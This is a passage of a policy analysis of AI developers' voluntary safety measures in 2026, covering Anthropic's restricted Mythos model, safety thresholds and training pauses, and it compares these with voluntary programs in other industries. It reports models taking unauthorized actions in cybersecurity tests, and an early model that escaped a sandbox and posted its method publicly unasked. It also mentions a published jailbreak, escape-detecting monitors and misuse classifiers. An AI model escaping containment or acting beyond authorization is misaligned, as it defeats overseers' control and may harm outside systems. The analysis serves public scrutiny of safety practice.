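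If Astra had turned out to be below Critical, OpenAI would have lost some research time and perhaps delayed a product by a few weeks. It would have kept the isolated test environments and the monitoring, which it would soon have needed for a stronger model. Those losses are small compared with another break-in by a more capable model, so the precaution was sound given what OpenAI knew on August 7.

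## Claude Mythos: restrictions that no threshold required

On April 7, 2026, four months before OpenAI gave Astra its provisional rating, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. Anthropic had found that the model could discover and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, and gave it only to organizations that would use it for defense. Anthropic's safety policy had no cybersecurity levels like those in the framework OpenAI used to rate Astra.

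### What the policy required

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) had taken effect five days earlier. Its four capability thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. In a footnote to the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

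The rest of the system card is consistent with the footnote. Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risks its policy covers remained low, and that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone. The policy would have let it sell the model to the public with its usual biology safeguards. The restriction is therefore over-compliance in response to a risk the policy did not cover.

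To satisfy SB 53, Anthropic keeps a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes as covering "cyber offense" and sorting capabilities into tiers. The footnote does not mention this framework, so it is unclear whether Anthropic also had a legal obligation to restrict access. But Anthropic wrote that it had "elected" to do so and cited its test findings, not a rule, as the reason.

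Anthropic revised its voluntary policy three times between April and July, and in May it rewrote the threshold for novel weapons, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has no threshold for cyberattacks. In June, however, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would make developers test for four catastrophic risks, including offensive cyber operations.

### Project Glasswing

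Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing and intended it to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had models as capable as Mythos Preview. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and said it would donate $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, participants could keep using the model at $25 per million input tokens (chunks of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

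The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests in three categories: prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, high-risk uses such as developing exploits, and everyday security work such as looking for flaws. Because defenders need to do much of what attackers do, Anthropic did not block requests in any category and relied mainly on choosing who could use the model.

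According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June 2, and the company was adding about 150 organizations to the original 50 or so.

### The evidence for the capability

Anthropic's examples included flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found another in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the computer.

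Mythos Preview solved all 35 hacking puzzles that Anthropic ran from the Cybench set on every attempt, so that test could no longer measure progress. On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known flaws in real software, it scored 0.83, against 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. A third test used crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview turned four of the underlying bugs into working exploits, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and not reliably. Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox and some other defenses for this test, so these exploits did not amount to breaking into Firefox as people use it.

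The UK government's AI Security Institute independently reached a similar view. In its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

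### Was it overstated?

Some people doubted the announcement from the start. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a skeptic who thought it "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. Others pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that its release had caused no catastrophe.

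The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence two months later in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills and reaches a different conclusion about each.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index of exploitation ability and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had seemed similarly capable partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and partly because both scored near the maximum on older tests. The uneventful release of GPT-5.5 is therefore poor evidence that a public release of Mythos Preview would have been safe.

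The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Twenty-one notable organizations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million to spend on looking, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the earlier tools.

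Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities were "not just hype" and that making them widely available would probably force software makers to fix flaws much faster. Anthropic's claim of a leap in both skills was therefore established for exploiting flaws but not for finding them. Exploitation matters more for the decision to restrict the model, because an attacker gains little from a flaw without a way to exploit it.

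### Fable 5 and the return to general release

In April, Anthropic said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped to release models of the same class once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to try the new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first. Nine weeks after the announcement, it released a new model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

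| Model | Released | Who could use it | High-risk cybersecurity requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | Project Glasswing partners | Monitored but not blocked |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | General public | Blocked, with most answered by a weaker model |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 | Glasswing partners and a few other trusted users | Some safeguards lifted |

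When a request to Fable 5 touches a high-risk area such as biology or cybersecurity, Anthropic's classifiers block the answer and in most cases pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the rerouting as automatic. Users still get an answer, but from a model less useful to an attacker. Anthropic's 2025 policy had listed the same technique as an interim measure.

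Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic said the rerouting affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions and that its testers had found no universal jailbreaks. The company also began keeping all traffic for 30 days. It had deliberately set the filters to block too much, and TechSpot reported that Anthropic acknowledged some harmless questions would go to the older model. The 5 percent figure does not measure how many of the rerouted requests were harmless.

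Within days, on June 10, someone published a jailbreak for Fable 5, and on June 12 the White House barred foreign nationals from using either new model. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak exposed only minor flaws that people already knew about. By June 15, it had sent senior staff to Washington to negotiate with the Commerce Department.

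In October, Anthropic turned selective access into a standing program with three tiers and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. Security professionals can apply. All three tiers include a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

### The training pause

Around September 1, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some of its training and testing that summer. In three incidents it had reported in July, its models had taken unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests that it ran without the usual safeguards. In one, a configuration error had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. Separately, Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

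Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests too. The company also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the time of the disclosure, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

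Anthropic used the time to build a system that scans a model's actions as it works and stops anything that looks like an escape attempt. It also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. About 150 product engineers moved to security and related work, although Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that those moves began in April, before the incidents.

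No threshold in Anthropic's policy required this pause either. For misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, version 3.4 commits the company to describing its models' behavior and its monitoring in regular risk reports, but does not specify when training should stop. The pause was less precautionary than the restriction on Mythos Preview, however, because Anthropic was responding to things its models had already done. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called such pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

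### Good judgment or unchecked discretion

Anthropic's supporters can argue that it did what a responsible company should do when its rules fail to cover a risk. It had acknowledged in 2025 that it did not know where to set a threshold for cyberattacks. When a model turned out to be dangerous in that area, Anthropic gave up general sales of its best product, gave cyber defenders a head start, and later released a version that it thought the public could use. Anthropic was not alone in taking the danger seriously. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the think tank IAPS urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action.

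A critic can reply that Anthropic alone decided how dangerous the model was, who could have it and when the restriction would end. The decision was also good publicity, because calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises how capable it is. On June 1, less than eight weeks after the announcement, Anthropic filed confidentially to go public. The Next Web put the company's valuation at close to $1 trillion.

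The timing shows that Anthropic stood to benefit, but it is weak evidence of motive. If publicity were the main explanation, the capability would probably have looked weaker once outsiders examined it, but the part concerning exploits did not. The UK government, Anthropic's partners and the maintainers of curl all tested the model or its findings, so the complaint that nobody outside could check is also too broad.

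Outsiders could not check the decision because Anthropic published no rule that explained why about 50 organizations should have the model instead of ten or 500, or what would justify a public release. Anthropic, or another company with the same test results, could have released the model to everyone.

The staged release also made it harder to apply a rule that the policy did contain. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes its assessment of the risks. It did so in the system card on April 7, but by then many partners had been using the model for weeks. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company missed its own deadline. It is debatable whether giving partners private access triggers that deadline.

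### What a written threshold would have changed

If Anthropic had adopted OpenAI's High level, Mythos Preview would almost certainly have reached it, given the model's record of finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards against misuse that it trusted, so it would have been obliged to keep the model from the public in April, much as it did voluntarily.

The Critical level, which requires success against many hardened systems, would have made more difference. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and had developed many exploits on its own. But in an outside tester's evaluation, it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Given this mixed evidence, Anthropic could hardly have ruled out Critical.

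A Critical rating would have mattered most inside Anthropic, where staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic first spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage the company's systems, which it had never done before. Even so, when testers told an early version to escape a sandbox, it did, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. A threshold like OpenAI's would have required Anthropic to decide on internal controls before staff began using the model, and might have led it to tighten its test environments before the July incidents.

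A threshold could also have set conditions for ending the restriction. Under the ASL-3 rules of 2025, Anthropic had to show that its defenses met a written standard before releasing a model that needed them. Its policy had no comparable standard for Fable 5's cybersecurity filters. When the government and Anthropic disagreed about the June jailbreak, no shared scale existed for rating it. Anthropic later proposed one.

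The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member of the industry group treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that thresholds for them are difficult to set and test. A threshold based on Cybench would have been useless by April. How much a model helps attackers also depends on what existing tools can do, which changes over time. SecurityBrief UK reported that Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks used the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw disclosed in 2021. A model that found the flaw before its disclosure would have helped attackers a great deal, but one that finds it today gives them no advantage because ordinary scanners can find it too.

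A threshold defined by real-world effects would stay useful longer than one tied to a test score, but Anthropic would still have to judge whether a model had reached it. The threshold would be easiest to enforce if Anthropic stated it, along with the safeguards it triggers, in its compliance framework for SB 53 as well as in its voluntary policy.

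## Anthropic's AI research threshold and release pause, November 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for automated AI research. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed training the next one. The 2025 policy required safeguards at each threshold. Version 3, which replaced it in February 2026, imposes far fewer such requirements, so most of what Anthropic did in November was voluntary.

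### What version 3 requires

In version 3, Anthropic dropped the general rule that, before releasing a model, it must either rule out that the model has reached a threshold or apply the matching safeguards. For each of its four capability thresholds, Anthropic now lists two sets of measures. One is its own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. The other, stricter set is its recommendation for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

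The two lists are almost the same for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 measures it first applied to Claude Opus 4, including classifiers at least as robust as the original ones, and it expects to meet the industry standard as well. For novel weapons, it will extend protections at least that strong to more kinds of use. Anthropic dropped the clause that made it "act as though" a model had crossed a threshold when this was uncertain, but in biology, keeping ASL-3 as a minimum has much of the same effect.

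AI research is where Anthropic's recommendations to developers differ most from its own plan. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including hackers backed by leading states and the developer's own chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends that the developer show its models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic itself plans research, monitoring and testing toward those ends, and says it cannot guarantee how safe AI this advanced will be.

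Anthropic has replaced the fixed higher levels with published documents. It sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress, but it calls the goals "not hard commitments". Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report, which explains what its models can do, how well its safeguards work, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if other companies' models already pose much the same one. If the comparison with other companies' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

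Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must wait until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it must match their safety measures before continuing. Anthropic may be more cautious than this, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

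### Why Anthropic gave up the stricter promise

Anthropic feared that a promise to pause unilaterally could backfire, because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped to build better safeguards while others kept developing AI, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

The company also doubted that it could keep the old promise. RAND, a research organization, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

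Anthropic's experience with precaution had also been disappointing. It had hoped to use evidence that a model had reached a threshold to persuade governments and competitors to act. In practice, it applied safeguards because it was unsure whether its models had reached a threshold, and that uncertainty was a weak argument for others to do the same.

Anthropic has dropped its original general pledge to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, but it still has to delay in two situations. PC Gamer criticized the company for replacing the pledge with softer language about responsible development, but overlooked those two situations.

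The collective-action argument is a strong reason for an exception to the duty to pause, but a weaker reason for the rule Anthropic adopted. A company should not have to stop indefinitely while reckless competitors overtake it. But Anthropic could have kept the duty and excused itself when it had evidence that competitors were racing ahead without safeguards. Under version 3, it has to pause only when it has evidence that competitors are behind or safe. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell, and in those cases it has no duty to pause. It also wrote that the race it feared had "not yet arisen", so it relaxed the rule before it needed to.

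### When progress doubles

The AI research threshold covers systems that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research. Progress there could make every other danger arrive sooner, particularly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors.

In version 3.0, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It has since revised the test twice. Under version 3.4, in force since July, there are two ways to meet it. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has three conditions:

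- Anthropic must "observe or expect" at least double the normal rate of progress. The normal rate is the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, or the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
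- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together amount to a ninefold scale-up. A company progressing at double that rate would therefore achieve an 81-fold (9 × 9) scale-up in one year. An 18-fold scale-up would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate. Making every researcher twice as productive might not be enough to double the rate, because progress does not necessarily rise in proportion to research effort.

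The July revision settled how the threshold applies when AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose that progress would have fallen to threefold a year without AI, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the exponential growth rate, yet Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, since progress is no faster than before and might continue at that pace. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway improvement, but it also means that AI could be doing a large share of Anthropic's research before the company meets the threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

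### From "not crossed" to "met"

Anthropic's case that it was below the threshold weakened during 2026. In February, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model scored too high on most relevant tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

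In April, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold either, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. *Overview*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that a broad index of AI capabilities was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts placed the change in trend. Most of that range is above a doubling, so Anthropic's conclusion depended on its view that advances by human researchers had caused the acceleration. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold and was not close to substituting for its researchers.

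By August, the margin was very small. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's risk report that month put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which read the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. If this factor measures progress in the same way as the policy's example, it corresponds to a scale-up of about 76-fold a year, compared with the 81-fold that counts as a doubling. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

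The next change came in documents for investors. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure US companies make before they first sell shares to the public. Zinner compared its wording on acceleration with that of two later amendments. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

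One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the card is about one model and the filing is about the pace of Anthropic's research as a whole, and either can meet the threshold under the policy. But a customer who read only the system card would have had a very different impression from an investor who read the filing. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

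### Precaution or compliance?

Anthropic was complying with its policy, not taking an extra precaution, when it made a determination about models that did not exist yet. The policy's test covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes, so the company met the threshold once it expected a doubling that met the other conditions. The case is close to the reverse of ChatGPT agent, where OpenAI applied the stricter safeguards without determining that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic made the determination but was still "evaluating the implications", according to the filing.

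The rule itself is cautious because its test includes expectations, which can give an earlier warning than benchmark scores alone. Those scores reflect how fast progress was when researchers were building the tested models, so a company that waits for them may learn of an acceleration months after it began. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are also meant to give early warning.

However, Anthropic's policy uses the word "expect" without specifying how likely the doubling must be or how soon it must come. A company that thinks AI will eventually automate its research could say at almost any time that it expects a doubling, or put off saying so. Amodei (2026) had already written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that AI had been advancing very fast since about the summer. Given that view and METR's estimate, the determination could as easily have been late as early. Outsiders cannot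 tell which, because Anthropic redacted forecasts for its future models, and the filing does not identify the models or give a date.

### What the determination set in motion

Meeting the threshold had few binding consequences. The policy's strictest duties apply only when a particular model is "highly capable", and Anthropic had not described any of its models that way.

| Duty or plan under version 3.4 | When it applies | Effect of the November determination |
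|---|---|---|
| Ambitious security research, monitoring of all critical AI development work, alignment tests, and better in-house searches for jailbreaks | At the threshold | Applies, largely as goals that Anthropic can revise |
| A statement of whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold and meets the recommended industry standard | In every Risk Report | Applies to the next report, due by February 2027 |
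| Outside review of the Risk Report | When a significantly redacted report covers a highly capable model | Not until Anthropic finds that a model is highly capable |
| A separate public analysis within 30 days | When Anthropic determines that a model in internal use may pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analyzed publicly | Depends on the models it has not released |
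| A delay until Anthropic can argue that the risk is contained | When it has or will soon have a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Probably does not apply |

The last row depends on how close Anthropic's competitors are. Amodei wrote on November 30 that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could therefore hardly have clear evidence that no competitor would soon reach the same level. The other promise to delay requires strong evidence that every such competitor has contained the risk. That evidence would be hard to find after a summer in which models from several companies broke into outside systems.

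Anthropic went further on outside review than it had to. METR had examined the full AI research section of the August report, although Anthropic had not found any model in it to be highly capable. A strict reader might still object that a company that expects to double the pace of AI progress owes the public more than a set of goals and its next regular report.

The light consequences also affect how much credit Anthropic deserves for its determination. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its framework would have required it to stop development if adequate safeguards had not been ready. Anthropic could declare its threshold met without stopping anything. A company can more easily be candid about meeting a threshold when the consequences are modest, which is an argument for keeping them modest, but such a threshold also does little to restrain the company.

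### The pause of November 30

Amodei announced the pause in an essay about regulating AI. Johnson (2026) described a six-week delay to a model's release in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, but in the essay the six weeks apply to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a new model. The pause in releases is a separate measure with no fixed end date.

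| Measure | Amodei's reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in the general release of new frontier models | The classifiers against misuse were not good enough for more capable models | Until the classifiers improve |
| Limited internal use of one frontier model | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | No date given |
| Delay in pretraining the next model | Better security for the weights and better alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
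| Wait before a new frontier model can help improve later ones | A first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement | 14 days per model, as a trial |

Amodei said he might extend the pretraining delay if Anthropic had not made enough progress by January. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others.

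The text of the policy probably did not require any of these measures. For biology, Anthropic has to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the original ones from 2025. A model released with classifiers of that strength would have complied, even if its greater abilities called for stronger ones. Version 3.4 has no threshold for cyberattacks. The release pause was therefore over-compliance, at least with the voluntary policy.

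Under the 2025 policy, inadequate classifiers would have obliged Anthropic to hold back any model that needed ASL-3. In November 2026 it made the same decision at its own discretion. Amodei described the standard the classifiers had to meet only as the one "that we believe more capable models require". Unless Anthropic publishes a more precise version, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the pause ended because the classifiers improved or because the company accepted a lower standard.

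The measures differ in how closely they relate to the AI research threshold. The release pause is only loosely related, because better misuse classifiers mainly protect against misuse by customers. The pretraining delay is more closely related, since weight security and alignment are both part of Anthropic's plan for a company that has met the threshold. The 14-day wait addresses the danger directly by keeping each new model out of capabilities research during that time. The determination may well have influenced the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait, which both came within weeks of it, but Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary decision to hold the company "to a higher standard of safety".

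He also denied that a safety or security incident, or a credible concern about one, had caused the delay. Nolan noted that rumors had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found new ways to defeat encryption, which the company had not confirmed when the essay appeared.

### Pausing while racing

Anthropic announced the pause at a difficult time for its reputation. When its shares began trading on November 19, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. A coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The stock offering had raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The shares rose about 7 percent after Amodei announced the pause.

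Some critics doubted that the pause would slow Anthropic much. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effects of each measure with a model of how AI speeds up AI research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

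Lifland rated the waiting period more highly. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait while AI is speeding up its own development, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay those milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. All these figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, but the ranking is more credible than the exact numbers because a wait that applies to every new model can add up, unlike a single delay to one stage of training.

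Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A six-week delay could take away much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor while hardly changing when the industry reaches a dangerous capability.

Other critics object to the strategy behind the pause. Amodei rejects stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and defends staying at the frontier as a way to raise other companies' standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to race too, and that the safety standards it wants them to copy are "woefully inadequate". A day before the announcement, CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*,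 had argued that Anthropic in effect plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead for safety research before finishing the race. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic could not pause for long when it most needed to.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would support a full pause only if several leading developers in several countries stopped together. The November measures are consistent with this position, since Anthropic kept developing AI throughout. But they slightly weaken the collective-action argument for version 3. Anthropic judged that it could hold back releases and delay a major training run without waiting for other developers, so it could presumably have promised in advance to do so.

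The pause may not have slowed Anthropic down. In a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next six weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if such a public claim were false, someone inside the company might expose it. A third noted that Anthropic had moved staff to safety work, which an ordinary gap between training runs would not explain. Anthropic could answer the question by sharing its training schedule from before the decision. Outside evaluators, including METR, may be able to check the schedule because Anthropic has given them access similar to that of its employees.

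## Early adoption of stricter standards in other industries

Companies in other industries have also adopted strict standards before any law required them to, and researchers have had decades to measure what followed. Five cases are relevant to AI developers: a government program to cut toxic releases, a chemical industry code, DuPont's exit from ozone-depleting chemicals, capital rules for banks, and laboratory biosafety. Early adoption helped raise the standard for everyone in some of these cases, but in at least one it mostly improved the reputation of companies that had changed little.

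### The EPA's 33/50 program

Since 1987, US factories have had to report their releases of certain toxic chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to go further and cut their releases of 17 of these chemicals. The national goal was to reduce releases from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Companies could set their own targets or none at all, and could drop out without penalty. Participants got certificates and favorable publicity in return.

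The country reached the 50 percent goal in 1994, a year early, according to the EPA's final record of the program (1999). About 1,300 companies had joined, only 13 percent of those eligible, but they accounted for more than 60 percent of the 1988 releases. The EPA had concentrated on the roughly 500 largest polluters, and 64 percent of them took part. By 1995 participants had cut their releases by 64 percent, compared with 40 percent for nonparticipants. The 186 participants that missed their pledges cut theirs by only 14 percent.

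Much of the reduction in releases would probably have happened without the program. More than a quarter of the reduction between 1988 and 1995 came before the program began. Two of the 17 chemicals also damage the ozone layer, and the United States was already banning them under an international treaty. Releases of the other 15 fell by 40 percent between 1990 and 1995, compared with 47 percent for all 17.

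The gap between participants and other companies is also less impressive than it looks, because it was there before the program. The EPA's totals can be converted into average yearly cuts:

| | 1988–1990, before the program | 1990–1995, during the program |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10.8% a year | 14.6% a year |
| Other companies | 3.6% a year | 8.5% a year |

Both groups sped up their reductions, and the companies that stayed out sped up slightly more. These totals cannot show whether the program caused the reductions, since it may have influenced companies that never joined. Releases of the targeted chemicals fell much faster during the program than releases of other reported chemicals, which dropped by 25 percent. But some of the 17 targeted chemicals faced other regulation, so the program does not explain all of that difference.

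Economists disagree about how much of the decline was due to the program rather than these other causes. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) summarizes the early dispute, in which one study credited the program with significant reductions and a later one argued that the effect vanished after accounting for changes over time that affected all companies. The disagreement continued in research on individual factories. Bi and Khanna (2012) found that participating facilities cut their releases significantly faster than others, though the effect was stronger in some parts of their analysis than in others.

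Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, found no effect from individual factories' commitments. They looked only at companies that had joined the program, and compared the 126 factories that made their own commitments with 1,908 that did not. Releases fell by 46 percent at the committed factories and 43 percent at the others, and they could not attribute the decline to participation. A company got its publicity even if only one of its factories took part, so a factory gained almost nothing extra by committing. The study is therefore good evidence that a pledge with no reward or penalty attached does little, but weaker evidence about the program as a whole, because the publicity may have led companies to cut releases.

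The program did change how factories handled waste. *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, 2017) studied about 12,000 plants and found that participants became more likely to prevent pollution at its source, and also more likely to recycle their waste, burn it for energy or treat it. The strongest effect was on treatment, which the EPA ranked last among these methods. After the program ended in 1995, participants remained more likely to recycle, burn or treat waste, but not to prevent it. Companies were judged on a single total, so they had little reason to favor prevention as the EPA did.

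There is no data source on AI safeguards as good as the Toxics Release Inventory. Researchers could argue about 33/50 for twenty years because every large factory, whether or not it had joined the program, had to report the same quantities in the same units, and this reporting began before the program did. Nobody has comparable figures on harm from AI models with and without the safeguards OpenAI put on ChatGPT agent. The EPA also set the goal and dates for 33/50, whereas OpenAI wrote its own threshold and chose when to act on it.

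### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. By 1990, only 14 percent of Americans viewed the industry favorably, down from 30 percent a decade earlier. Its main US trade association had responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code all its members had to adopt. Nash notes in a chapter on such codes that they have emerged in industries the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

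The code contained more than 100 management practices, some of which went beyond the law, but it did not set pollution levels that companies had to meet. A company had to show "ongoing reduction" of its waste, which it could in principle do by using less office paper. Each year it graded its own progress and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

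King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used ten years of Toxics Release Inventory reports from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. In 1990, 130 of the firms were members.

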